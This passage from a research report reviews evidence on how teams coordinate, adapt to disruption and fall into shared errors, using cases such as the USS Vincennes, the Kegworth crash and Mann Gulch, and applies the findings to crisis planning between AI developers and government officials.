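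The experiment is closer to a real surprise than the surgical studies, most of which concern operations that the staff know well. But its result depends heavily on how stability is measured, and a more traditional analysis of the same teams did not show the differences. The intact teams had also worked together for only one earlier session, which may be enough to form a habit but not to learn much about a colleague. Surgeons and anaesthetists who have worked together for years may know each other well enough to adapt together.

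A crisis group should therefore vary who works with whom during exercises. Participants would get to know more of their colleagues, and the group would be less likely to depend on a single pair who always solve problems in the same way. This would also help when people change jobs.

### How airlines manage with strangers

Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996) point out in *Crew resource management* that most airline crews work together only briefly before their members join other crews, although some military units keep the same crew together indefinitely. Airlines rely on training rather than familiarity. Two pilots who have never met can fly a plane together because they have learned the same procedures and understand each role in the same way.

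One pilot flies the aircraft while the other monitors, and they usually swap roles on alternate flights. The monitoring pilot works through checklists, calls out information such as the aircraft's height at set points, and challenges any error the flying pilot makes. Each pilot therefore knows what to expect from the other and when, whoever the other is. If the monitoring pilot misses a callout, the flying pilot can notice that something is wrong.

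This gives strangers part of a teamwork model before they meet, but they still don't know each other's abilities or habits. A first officer knows that the captain should abandon an unstable approach, but not whether this captain tends to decide late.

Standard language helps in a similar way. A limited vocabulary leaves fewer ways to misunderstand a message, and a pilot who reads an instruction back lets the sender correct any mistake. *Communication variations and aircrew performance* (Kanki, Greaud and Irwin, 1989) analysed the speech of 18 pilots in a simulator, including whether they answered or acknowledged each other. It suggests that a standard form of communication should make coordination easier, presumably because each pilot can then predict what kind of reply is coming.

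Captains also use their first minutes with a crew to get people in separate roles working as a team. Ginnett (1987) followed airline crews from their first briefing through a three-day trip and could predict from the briefing how well each crew would perform. According to the National Academies, effective captains encouraged open communication, explained roles and treated the cabin staff as part of the crew. Experts had already rated the captains as outstanding or deficient, so the crews' performance may have depended more on the captain's overall skill than on the briefing itself. Still, a briefing takes a crisis group little time or effort.

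Standard roles are weakest where a junior member has to contradict a senior one. In 31 of the 37 accidents that the NTSB studied, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error, although monitoring was part of the job. Most often, a captain failed to act on a warning or change a plan, and the first officer did not challenge it. These cases show that giving someone the duty to object is not always enough, but because the study covered only accidents, it doesn't indicate how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights.

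The NTSB therefore recommended that pilots practise challenging errors in the simulator. It suggested having the flying pilot make a mistake on purpose, because a good pilot might otherwise make none for the other to challenge. It also thought this training might be especially useful for crew members who do not know each other.

Airlines can rely on standard roles because every pilot spends years learning them. According to a training article in *Flight Safety Digest* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990), airlines have standardised procedures so that crew members "can theoretically work together", but the article warns against a programme in which everything is planned in advance. Emergency services also use common roles across agencies through the Incident Command System.

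AI developers and government officials share no comparable training, but they could copy some of the habits. For example, whoever receives a request to restrict a model could read the request back before acting, and one person on each call could be assigned to question the leader's account. An exercise could test that role as the NTSB suggests, by having the leader state something false and seeing whether anyone objects.

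## What lets a team adapt when its routines stop working?

Standard roles and procedures let strangers fly an aircraft together, but only while the procedures fit the situation. When they stop fitting, the crew has to notice, drop its old way of working and find another. A team's performance before the change is a poor guide to whether it will adapt. Teams adapt better when they diagnose the problem together while it is still unfolding, and when they have practised with their usual routines disrupted. It is less clear whether starting with similar mental models helps.

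### Routine and adaptive experts

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of expert. A routine expert is fast and accurate as long as conditions stay the same. An adaptive expert also understands why each step works, and so can change the procedure or invent a new one when conditions change. For example, an amateur gardener may grow flowers for years in a climate-controlled greenhouse without knowing what is in the fertiliser. A farmer who has grown rice through bad weather and plant disease has had to vary the usual methods and has seen the results.

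Hatano and Inagaki suggested that practice produces adaptive experts under three conditions. The work has to vary enough for the standard method to fail sometimes. Learners need room to experiment, because people working for a reward tend to stick to the method they trust. And the people around them have to value understanding as well as quick results. Hatano and Inagaki called these ideas speculative, though one of their experiments fits the second condition. Students who expected someone to evaluate their translation of a letter looked up more words than other students but did less to bring out its implied meanings.

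If this is right, a crisis exercise that senior officials watch and grade may train routine experts, since nobody will want to try something that might fail. But Hatano and Inagaki wrote about individuals, often children, and a team of adaptive experts could still fail if each member changed the procedure differently.

### The adaptation cycle

*Understanding team adaptation* (Burke, Stagl and colleagues, 2006) describes adaptation by a whole team as a cycle. The team assesses the situation by noticing a cue and working out what it means. It then makes a plan, carries it out and learns from the result.

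Suppose a hospital's computer system fails during a busy night. A nurse notices that laboratory results have stopped arriving, and the team works out that the cause is a system-wide failure, not a slow laboratory. They decide to have a porter carry the results on paper. The porter brings a pile in no particular order, so the team asks the laboratory to mark the urgent ones.

This team would have had an easier night if the hospital had already practised working on paper. A 1999 theory by Kozlowski and colleagues distinguishes between selecting a different way of working the team already knows and inventing a new one. Plans and drills can give a team more options to select from, but a truly novel event may require invention.

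The cycle is a way to organise research, and teams that complete it do not always perform well. *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) found this in two laboratory experiments with 144 teams in all. A team can notice a change, plan and act, and still choose badly or take too long.

### A broken link

In *Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change*, LePine (2005) ran an experiment that deliberately disrupted the routines of 64 three-person student teams. The teams judged how threatening a series of aircraft were. Each member had a speciality and needed one figure from a teammate. For example, Bravo measured how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending and used a menu command to send the figure to Charlie, the only member who could interpret it. The link between Bravo and Charlie began losing messages at the 44th of 83 aircraft and failed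 completely after the 63rd.

Bravo and Charlie could not write to each other, so the best workaround needed all three members. Charlie had to say that the figure was missing, Bravo had to send it to a new recipient, the leader Alpha, and Alpha had to take on the job of typing it in a message to Charlie.

When the link failed permanently, a team had about a 28 per cent chance of using a workaround. After ten more aircraft, the chance had risen to only 52 per cent. Teams that had judged aircraft more accurately before the fault were not detectably more likely to adapt (the correlation was 0.14).

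The messages members sent one another during the disruption were a better guide to whether a team would adapt. Two raters judged how much each team diagnosed the problem and discussed other ways of working. LePine's figures imply that a team one standard deviation above average on this rating had about 2.6 times the odds of having adapted by the time the link failed completely. The same kind of discussion before the fault did not predict adaptation. Teams that discussed their scores during the disruption were less likely to adapt, although such talk was associated with faster adaptation once the fault had stabilised.

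The figure of 2.6 probably overstates the benefit of discussion. A team that found the workaround early would have left messages about it, so the raters were partly scoring the adaptation itself. Not every team that waited deserves blame, either. Keeping the old routine would have been the better choice if the fault had been temporary, and for 20 aircraft nobody could tell whether it was.

LePine also gave some teams a hard target and others an easy one. On average this made no difference to adaptation, but the effect depended on what team members cared about. Where members cared strongly about looking competent, 23 per cent of teams with an easy target had adapted when the link failed for good, compared with 3 per cent of those with a hard target. Where members were keen to learn, a hard target made adapting more likely. This is consistent with Hatano and Inagaki's suggestion that people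 experiment less when they are worried about results.

*Team adaptation and postchange performance* (LePine, 2003), an earlier experiment with 73 student teams, also suggests that adapting takes different qualities from routine work. After an unforeseen change, teams did better if their members had higher cognitive ability, were more open to new experience and more driven to achieve, and were *less* dependable. They did better because they reorganised their roles more effectively. None of these traits had explained differences in performance before the change. An organisation that picks its crisis team from the people who run routine operations most reliably may therefore pick the wrong people, though one experiment with students is too little evidence to justify choosing undependable ones.

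### Revising a mental model

*Mental model updating and team adaptation* (Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu, 2013) measured teams' mental models, which neither of LePine's experiments did, and examined how much teams revised them after the task changed. Teams that revised their models more performed better afterwards, and the new ways of interacting they developed accounted for the benefit. But teams whose models were more similar or more accurate at the start were not detectably more likely to revise them.

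This result suggests that having a good model and replacing it are separate abilities, so building a common understanding may not be enough to prepare for a crisis. Revising the models may not have caused the better performance, though, since a team that stumbled on a better method would also change its beliefs.

In a later and more encouraging experiment, Uitdewilligen, Rico and Waller (2018, *Fluid and stable*) had 41 three-person teams fight simulated fires in nine scenarios over three days. At first there were many small fires, and the best strategy was to spot them early and put them out. From the fourth scenario, the fires were fewer but larger, often near houses, and all three members had to work together to contain them. From the seventh, strong and shifting winds made it impossible to put fires out as they started, so one member had to clear land with bulldozers beforehand while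 the others helped.

The researchers used software to find action patterns, which are sequences of actions that recur more often than chance would predict. For example, one member might repeatedly move a helicopter to a fire, a second use it to put the fire out, and a third refuel it. Teams developed more of these patterns as they gained experience, and the patterns became more strongly related to good results. Each change in the task reset that relation. Teams whose members had more similar taskwork models built up patterns faster and dropped them more sharply when the task changed.

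Uitdewilligen and his colleagues think that members with similar models realise together that their routine no longer fits, and can discuss the problem in the same terms. That is plausible, but teams with more patterns also had more patterns to lose. The second set of scenarios also had far fewer fires, which left fewer chances to repeat any sequence, so the number of patterns could have fallen even in teams that had not decided to change anything.

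The two experiments could both be right, because a team can stop doing something before it has worked out what to believe instead. Other studies give reason to doubt that similar models are always useful. Resick and colleagues found that the quality of a team's models was most strongly related to adaptation when members' models differed, and unrelated to it when they were alike. One possible reason is that when members already agree, nobody suggests another course.

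*Evolving team cognition*, a study of command-and-control teams, tracked members' pictures of the current situation, which change faster than their lasting mental models. Teams whose pictures changed more at the start were more effective in the end. Teams whose members' pictures grew more alike did better than teams whose members' pictures stayed about as similar as before, but no better than teams whose members' pictures grew apart. So continuing to revise their views may matter more for members than converging.

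Incentives can also affect how well a team adapts. In *Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, 62 three-person teams of Chinese students played a card game in an uncertain environment. Rewards for cooperation helped the teams update their shared mental models, while rewards for competition made it harder.

The best summary of the wider evidence is the meta-analysis *Team adaptation in context* (Christian, Christian and colleagues, 2017), which found that team processes and team cognition are both positively related to performance after a change. How much the processes matter depends on the kind of change. Christian and colleagues distinguish changes inside the team from changes outside it, and temporary changes from lasting ones. A team that loses its leader for an hour has a different problem from one whose opponent has permanently changed tactics, so a crisis planner can't assume that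 a habit that helped teams with one will help with the other.

### Fixed patterns in a crisis

Uitdewilligen and his colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller looked for recurring patterns in the talk of nuclear power plant crews. In non-routine situations, the better crews had fewer, shorter and simpler patterns. In 2016 Lei, Waller and colleagues studied 12 flight crews in a simulator and found that longer, more complex patterns went with better performance in routine flight but worse performance when conditions were not routine.

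Threat rigidity, a theory from 1981, would explain why weaker crews kept to fixed patterns. It holds that a group under threat takes in less information, centralises control and falls back on what it has learned best. But there is little direct evidence of this in teams, and the patterns may be a result of poor performance rather than a cause, since a crew that is stuck may keep asking the same questions after a faster crew has solved the problem and moved on.

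David and colleagues followed coordination more closely, in nine four-person teams of students learning to resuscitate patients. They sorted everything the team members said into 28 categories and calculated the entropy of each short run of utterances, a measure of how unpredictable the talk was:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of utterances in category *i*. If every utterance in a run is an instruction from the leader, *H* is 0. If four categories are equally common, *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. Peaks in *H* mark the points where the team shifts from one way of talking to another.

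Teams with more peaks received higher ratings from their instructors. After training, the correlation was about 0.70, but with nine teams this is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.93. David and colleagues also report that, after training, higher-rated teams spent more of their time in orderly coordination, so frequent change did not mean constant disorder. This second result is less certain, because some of the published statistics imply that orderly time explained 58 per cent of the variance in ratings, while others imply 37 per cent, which would not be statistically significant with nine teams.

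In the weaker teams, acknowledgements such as "OK" fell from 17 per cent of what members said in orderly periods to 3 per cent in disorderly ones. The better teams changed how they worked but kept acknowledging each other, so speakers knew whether anyone had heard them. This finding is useful for crisis planning, though a larger study is needed to confirm it.

### Perturbation training

If fixed patterns are a weakness in a crisis, trainers could try to stop teams from settling into them. In perturbation training, they disrupt the team's usual interactions while it is still learning the task. For example, they might cut the link that normally gives a drone pilot details of the next target, so that the pilot has to get them from someone else. Trainers do not tell the team how to solve the problem, because they want members to practice finding a new way to coordinate.

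In *Training adaptive teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared this method with cross-training and with procedural training, which teaches a standard sequence. They assigned each of 26 teams to one of the three kinds of training. Each team then flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how it adapted to something new.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Significantly better than both other groups in two of the three test missions |
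| Cross-training | Highest average performance in the other test mission, and a significant rise in shared knowledge of teamwork |
| Procedural | Least adaptive teams |

With only about nine teams in each group, the experiment could have missed smaller advantages and probably exaggerates those it found. The perturbation-trained teams had also practised the kind of skill the tests required. That is reasonable if real crises require it too, but the experiment cannot show that a team trained on broken links would also cope when, say, its goal changes.

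In two experiments, Georganta and colleagues found that teams that had already adapted to one change did no better than teams that had not. They suggest that working together gives a team what it needs to adapt, whether or not conditions are routine. Perturbation training may work because it keeps habits from forming, which a single later disruption would not do. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

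### Does a team think with what its members know?

The drone experiment poses a difficulty for research on shared mental models, because cross-training increased shared knowledge, yet the teams that adapted best had a different kind of training. Cooke, Gorman and others draw a wider conclusion in their theory of interactive team cognition. They argue that a team's thinking consists mainly of its members' interactions, with matching knowledge a smaller part.

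LePine's broken link illustrates the idea. Before the fault, no member needed to know the workaround, so a questionnaire would not have shown it in anyone's mental model. The team developed it when Charlie reported a missing figure and the others responded.

Gorman and Wiltshire (2022), in *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics*, make a related objection to how researchers measure teams. A questionnaire measures a team at one moment, which is adequate if the team settles into a steady state. They describe a 1998 experiment by Guastello and Guastello in which four players had to work out an unstated rule for the order in which to play cards. The players' coordination settled as they learned the rule, became highly unpredictable when they had to learn a different one, and then settled again. Gorman and Wiltshire argue that coordination outside the laboratory seldom settles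 for long, so measuring it at one moment will miss most of it.

Some researchers who study shared mental models reply by pointing to the size of the evidence. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded from 65 studies that teamwork has a "cognitive foundation", and Santos and colleagues call shared cognition pivotal for adapting to novel environments. In the tank-platoon experiment, mental models predicted performance more strongly when conditions were novel. But these findings are mostly correlations, and good interaction could produce both similar models and good performance.

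A better reply is to change the theory so that it covers mental models that go out of date. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) proposes that when the task changes, a team's model may no longer match the situation, depending on who is in the team and how it is organised. Rico, Antino and colleagues develop a similar theory in *Putting out the Fires*, based on a study of firefighting teams. A disruptive event opens a gap between what members expected and what they now see, and the team has to close it. On this account, members need a shared model to see that something is wrong and to explain the problem to one another, and they need to interact to replace that model.

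The drone experiment does not rule this out. Cross-trained teams adapted better than those with procedural training, as we would expect if shared knowledge helps. Perturbation-trained teams may also have learned things that the researchers' measures missed, such as which teammate can usually find another route for a message. The two sides could settle more of their disagreement by giving some teams matching knowledge but no joint practice, giving others varied joint practice but no lessons about one another's jobs, and then testing both on an unexpected problem.

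The disagreement matters to planners mainly because the two theories imply different preparation. If adaptation depends on knowledge, organisations could build much of that knowledge through documents and briefings, whereas if it depends on interaction, the people who will handle the crisis have to practise together. The drone experiment supports practice, but it is too small to show that briefings are useless.

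### What survives a surprise

Team members can share procedures, an understanding of roles, and ways of updating (agreed habits for finding out when something has changed and deciding how to respond). No experiment has compared how well the three hold up, but the fault in LePine's study shows how they can differ.

| What members share | What happened to it when the link failed | A parallel in an AI crisis |
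|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Bravo's instruction to send the figure straight to Charlie became useless | A developer is to report by a channel that the incident itself has made unsafe |
| Roles | Charlie was still the only one who could interpret the figure, but Alpha had to become a relay | Only the developer can still test the model, but someone new has to pass the results to ministers |
| Ways of updating | Teams in which members reported and discussed the problem were more likely to find a workaround | Each side says what it expected to receive and has not |

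Procedures are the most fragile, because they assume particular conditions. Knowledge of what each person is able or entitled to do holds up better than knowledge of who normally talks to whom. Ways of updating should last longest, since they do not depend on what the surprise is. They can still fail if people are too busy to use them, as the weaker resuscitation teams seem to have been when they stopped acknowledging one another.

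AI developers and officials could therefore agree on who may declare that a plan no longer applies and how that person will tell everyone else. LePine's teams had no such rule, and about half still had no workaround ten aircraft after the link failed permanently. Exercise organisers could also cut off a channel halfway through without warning, use a different fault each time, and leave the session ungraded so that people feel free to experiment.

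## When does a shared picture of the situation do harm?

A shared picture of the situation does harm when it is wrong and nobody on the team tests it. The members then act quickly and together on the same mistake. There is good experimental evidence that groups overlook facts known to only one member. The evidence is much weaker for groupthink, the popular theory that close-knit groups decide badly because their members seek agreement. Genuine disagreement seems to protect a group, but it requires at least one member who already holds a different view.

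At least three things can go wrong:

- In false agreement, members sincerely accept the same wrong account.
- In fixation, they settle on one account and then miss or explain away new evidence.
- In withheld doubt, some members suspect that the account is wrong but keep quiet to preserve agreement.

These failures can occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a leader who asks for objections may bring out a withheld doubt, but asking will not help a team in which nobody has doubts.

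### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the crew shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data.

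| Time (GMT) | What the crew did or believed | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An operator labels a new aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a code that airliners use |
| 06:50 | An operator sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter | Still only the code that airliners use |
| 06:51 | An officer reports an approaching F-14 to the regional commander | A climb through 7,000 feet |
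| 06:52 | The captain holds fire at 20 miles while the crew sends more warnings | A climb through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending | A climb through 11,000 feet |
| 06:54 | The captain fires two missiles | A climb to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit |

The false agreement began with a stray military code. The operator who identified aircraft had left the equipment aimed at the airport while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. It appeared only briefly, but another crew member labeled the airliner "F-14" on the ship's main display.

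The crew also had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had recently moved some F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Crews need such briefings, but these made an ambiguous aircraft look like the attack everyone had prepared for. Organisers of AI crisis exercises could create the same problem by repeatedly rehearsing one kind of crisis.

The crew then became fixated. The operator reported that the aircraft was descending while the screen showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what they expect. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator had confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its altitude.

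Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. The captain's main adviser on air defence, who had worked with these operators before and thought them reliable, passed the report on without checking the nearest screen and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." Such trust usually saves a team time, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody in a battle can double-check everything. But he also recommended that senior officers confirm any important report that changes the picture just before the captain fires.

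One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged this with a raised hand, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label. Speaking up helps little unless it leads to a check, so a team could agree beforehand that after any such doubt, someone must reread the key figure from the original data.

It is uncertain how much the shared mistake contributed to the decision to fire. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have seemed dangerous anyway. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so the comparison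 is not exact, but a different judgement was possible at the time.

The false account then spread beyond the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its usual air corridor, when it had been climbing inside it.

### Fixation in a cockpit

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in its *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (1990) that the combination of heavy vibration, noise and a smell of fire was outside the pilots' training and experience. The pilots quickly disengaged the automatic throttle and reduced power on the right engine, which was working normally.

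SHP's *Kegworth air crash, 1989* gives one reason for the pilots' mistake. They relied on knowledge of earlier 737s that did not apply to the new model. On the earlier aircraft, the right engine supplied air to the cabin, so smoke in the cabin suggested a fault in that engine.

The AAIB found that the damaged engine recovered while the healthy one was running down. This was "falsely confirming to the crew that they had acted correctly", according to the University of Bielefeld's *British Midland B737-400 at Kegworth*. The crew shut down the healthy engine and diverted to East Midlands Airport. On the final approach the damaged engine lost power, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-4Y0 G-OBME, Sunday 8 January 1989* records that 47 of the 126 people on board died.

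An improvement after an action is good evidence for a diagnosis only if the improvement would have been unlikely had the diagnosis been wrong. A team in this position can ask what else might have caused the improvement, then check something that would distinguish the two explanations, such as each engine's vibration reading.

The captain announced that the trouble was in the right engine. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames on the left, but nobody told the pilots. Those who had seen the flames were probably deferring to the pilots' expertise, and such deference can silence people as effectively as a wish for agreement.

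### Mann Gulch and the loss of any shared account

A team can also fail because it has no shared picture of the situation at all. The best-known study of this is the organisational theorist Karl Weick's 1993 reinterpretation of Norman Maclean's history of a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana. In August 1949 a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, expected an ordinary fire that they would have under control by the next morning, but it crossed the gulch and raced uphill towards them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then set fire to the grass ahead and called the others into the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody followed him. Dodge and two men who reached the ridge survived, but 13 others died.

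Weick argues that the crew members' understanding of the fire and their structure of roles collapsed together. In his account, men who had just thrown away their tools were no longer sure they were a firefighting team, and lighting another fire made no sense to people who did not know how Dodge, their foreman, reasoned. Weick is interpreting a single event, and some of the men may not have heard Dodge over the noise.

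Mann Gulch shows the danger of relying on constant doubt to prevent false agreement. Dodge's crew needed to trust the one person who had worked out what to do, while the Vincennes crew trusted one another's reports too readily, so no general rule about how much to trust colleagues would have prevented both disasters. Dodge's crew might have followed him if they had known about escape fires beforehand, and the Vincennes adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance.

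### Groupthink and its tests

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) sets out its steps. Groupthink is most likely when a close-knit group is under stress and isolated from experts, its leader pushes a favoured option, and its members do not search methodically for alternatives and have little hope of finding a better one. Members then seek agreement for its own sake. They censor themselves, explain away warnings and believe that the group cannot fail, and some, called "mindguards", shield the others from unwelcome information. As a result, they consider too few options and ignore the risks of the one they prefer.

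Janis developed the theory from four American policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, and two successes, including the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. These cases could not also test the theory, because Janis knew how each had ended, and it is easy to describe a group that failed as closed-minded.

Later tests gave the theory only partial support. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it in 25 years. Groups discussed less when their leaders told them to limit discussion, but few experiments produced the bad decisions the theory predicts, and how much members liked one another made little difference. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues had partial success in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, where they produced poor decisions by giving groups a common label and threatening their members' self-esteem.

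The case studies are somewhat more favourable. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the most ambitious, in which Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten political decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. Their results agreed with Janis's classification of the original cases. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were associated with agreement-seeking, while cohesion had little or no connection with it. But the accounts were written by people who knew the outcomes, so hindsight may have shaped these results too.

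McCauley's analysis, which Esser also summarises, suggests that groupthink covers two different failures. McCauley reexamined six decisions that seemed to involve groupthink and concluded that in two of them, on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members went along in public without agreeing in private. In the other four, members had sincerely come to share a mistaken view. If McCauley is right, encouraging people to speak up might not have changed much in those four cases.

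The findings on cohesion suggest that members of a crisis group can get to know one another without making bad decisions more likely. The leader's behavior and the way the group reaches decisions seem to matter more. For example, a study of the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean found most of the conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms, and attributed their absence to the jury's methodical procedures.

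### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also miss the right answer when nobody is under stress or hiding a doubt. This can happen in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where the facts that favour the best option are spread among the members, while the facts that everyone knows favour another option.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked three-person groups of students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, but in most groups each member read only six of them.

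| | What one member read | What the three knew together |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 3 advantages, 3 drawbacks | 7 advantages, 3 drawbacks |
| Candidates A, B and D, each | 4 advantages, 2 drawbacks | 4 advantages, 6 drawbacks |

C was the best candidate but looked like the worst to each member alone. All 19 groups whose members had read everything chose C, compared with only 40 of the 116 groups with a hidden profile (34 per cent). The experimenters had also given the groups a hint that nobody would give them in a real crisis, which was that one candidate was clearly best and each member had some unique information.

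The hidden-profile groups mentioned 79 per cent of the facts that everyone knew, but only 55 per cent of those that one member knew. Chance alone can produce such a gap. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a probability *q* of mentioning it. A fact that only one person knows then comes up with probability *q*, while one that all *n* members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With three members and *q* at 0.55, that is 91 per cent, so the observed gap was smaller than this simple model predicts. The imbalance grows with group size. A group of ten with *q* at 0.3 will hear 97 per cent of what everyone knows and 30 per cent of what only one person knows.

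Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, and Grote and Kozlowski (2023) report the main results in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*. Members shared common information two standard deviations more than unique information, a very large difference, and groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had the full information. If "eight times" refers to odds, as is usual in meta-analyses like this, a group that would succeed 80 per cent of the time with full information would succeed about 33 per cent of the time with a hidden profile. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, the same meta-analysis found that larger groups talk for longer but tend to spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

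Paying people to choose well does not seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, offered money for the best choice, and their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing, perhaps partly because members had forgotten some of what they had read. The groups that chose a pilot also had to rely on memory. Crisis teams can usually consult their notes, so the problem may be smaller for them than in these experiments. But notes do not remove it entirely, because people tend to give more weight to facts that fit the choice they have already made.

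### What helps a group correct itself

Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues also arranged for some groups to begin with disagreement.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed covered more of the facts and talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts before deciding.

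Having a member who is right clearly helps a group, but it is less certain that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong. In the published test, the benefit of such disagreement was just large enough to be statistically significant, but an exact test on the same counts gives about a 7 per cent probability of a difference this large by chance. When Stasser and Titus first studied hidden profiles in 1985, disagreement did not help at all. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues think the older experiment did not reliably create disagreement.

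A leader can also assign a devil's advocate to argue against the group's choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. It adds that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who genuinely disagreed prompted more and better ideas than one assigned to argue the other side. A crisis group would therefore do better to look for someone who really disagrees, and assign a devil's advocate only if it finds nobody.

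In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked students to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence helps if a group is overconfident, but the experiment did not test whether a premortem leads to a better plan or decision. A premortem is quick, though, and lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

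An outsider may be the best remedy for fixation. In 1984 David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies involving 23 nuclear power plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their slips in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses. Only someone with a fresh view discovered those. However, a simulation instructor may already know the answer, while an outsider in a real crisis would not. Organisers could keep one qualified person out of the early discussion and show that person the original data before sharing the group's conclusion.

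### Agreeing on roles while disagreeing about the problem

A team can agree in detail on its members' roles and still disagree about what is happening. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can agree on who may stop an operation while disagreeing about whether the patient is bleeding. Knowing each other's roles makes their disagreement more useful, because the anaesthetist knows whom to tell and how soon, and the surgeon knows what evidence the anaesthetist can see.

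Stasser and colleagues found direct support for this in 1995, when they asked groups to solve a fictional murder. Groups discussed more of the clues that only one member had when the experimenter announced who knew most about each suspect. The announcement gave members a shared knowledge of their roles but not a shared view of the case.

Evidence on adaptation also suggests that differences in knowledge can be valuable. Grote and Kozlowski report that in a 2017 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, performance after a change correlated at 0.30 with transactive memory and at 0.13 with shared mental models. However, meta-analyses of performance in general have disagreed about which of the two matters more.

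Differences in judgement protect a team only if members form their judgements separately. If two people each miss a kind of error 20 per cent of the time, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time when they check independently, but 20 per cent of the time when the second repeats the first's judgement. In practice the rate will fall between these figures, since colleagues often have the same training and look at the same screens.

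AI developers, safety researchers and officials already disagree about AI risk, so a crisis group that includes them might not need to create disagreement artificially. Its members could agree beforehand on who decides what. During the crisis, before the leader gives an opinion, each member could write down what they think is happening and one fact the others may not know.

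## Does shared understanding work across separate organisations?

Teams that depend on one another coordinate better when they understand how their work fits together, and training can improve that understanding. Leaders and liaison staff probably need it most. But nearly all the evidence comes from simulations in which every team had the same employer and worked towards the same score. It shows what helps teams that want to cooperate but find it difficult, and is of little use for predicting what would help organisations with different goals.

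### Teams of teams

In 2001 Mathieu, Marks and Zaccaro coined the term "multiteam system" for two or more teams that depend directly on one another to reach a common goal while pursuing more immediate goals of their own. Mathieu, Luciano and DeChurch (2018), in *Multiteam Systems*, distinguish this from one large team because each component team can act independently and its members depend on one another more than on people in other teams. The component teams may belong to different organisations, even competing ones.

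For example, a patient who is bleeding after a car crash may pass through three component teams.

| Team | Near-term goal | What it needs from another team |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance crew | Keep the patient alive on the journey, then be free for the next call | A decision on where to take the patient |
| Emergency department | Find the injury and make room for the next patient | The crew's account of the crash and of any treatment so far |
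| Surgical team | Stop the bleeding | Enough warning to prepare, and the results of blood tests |

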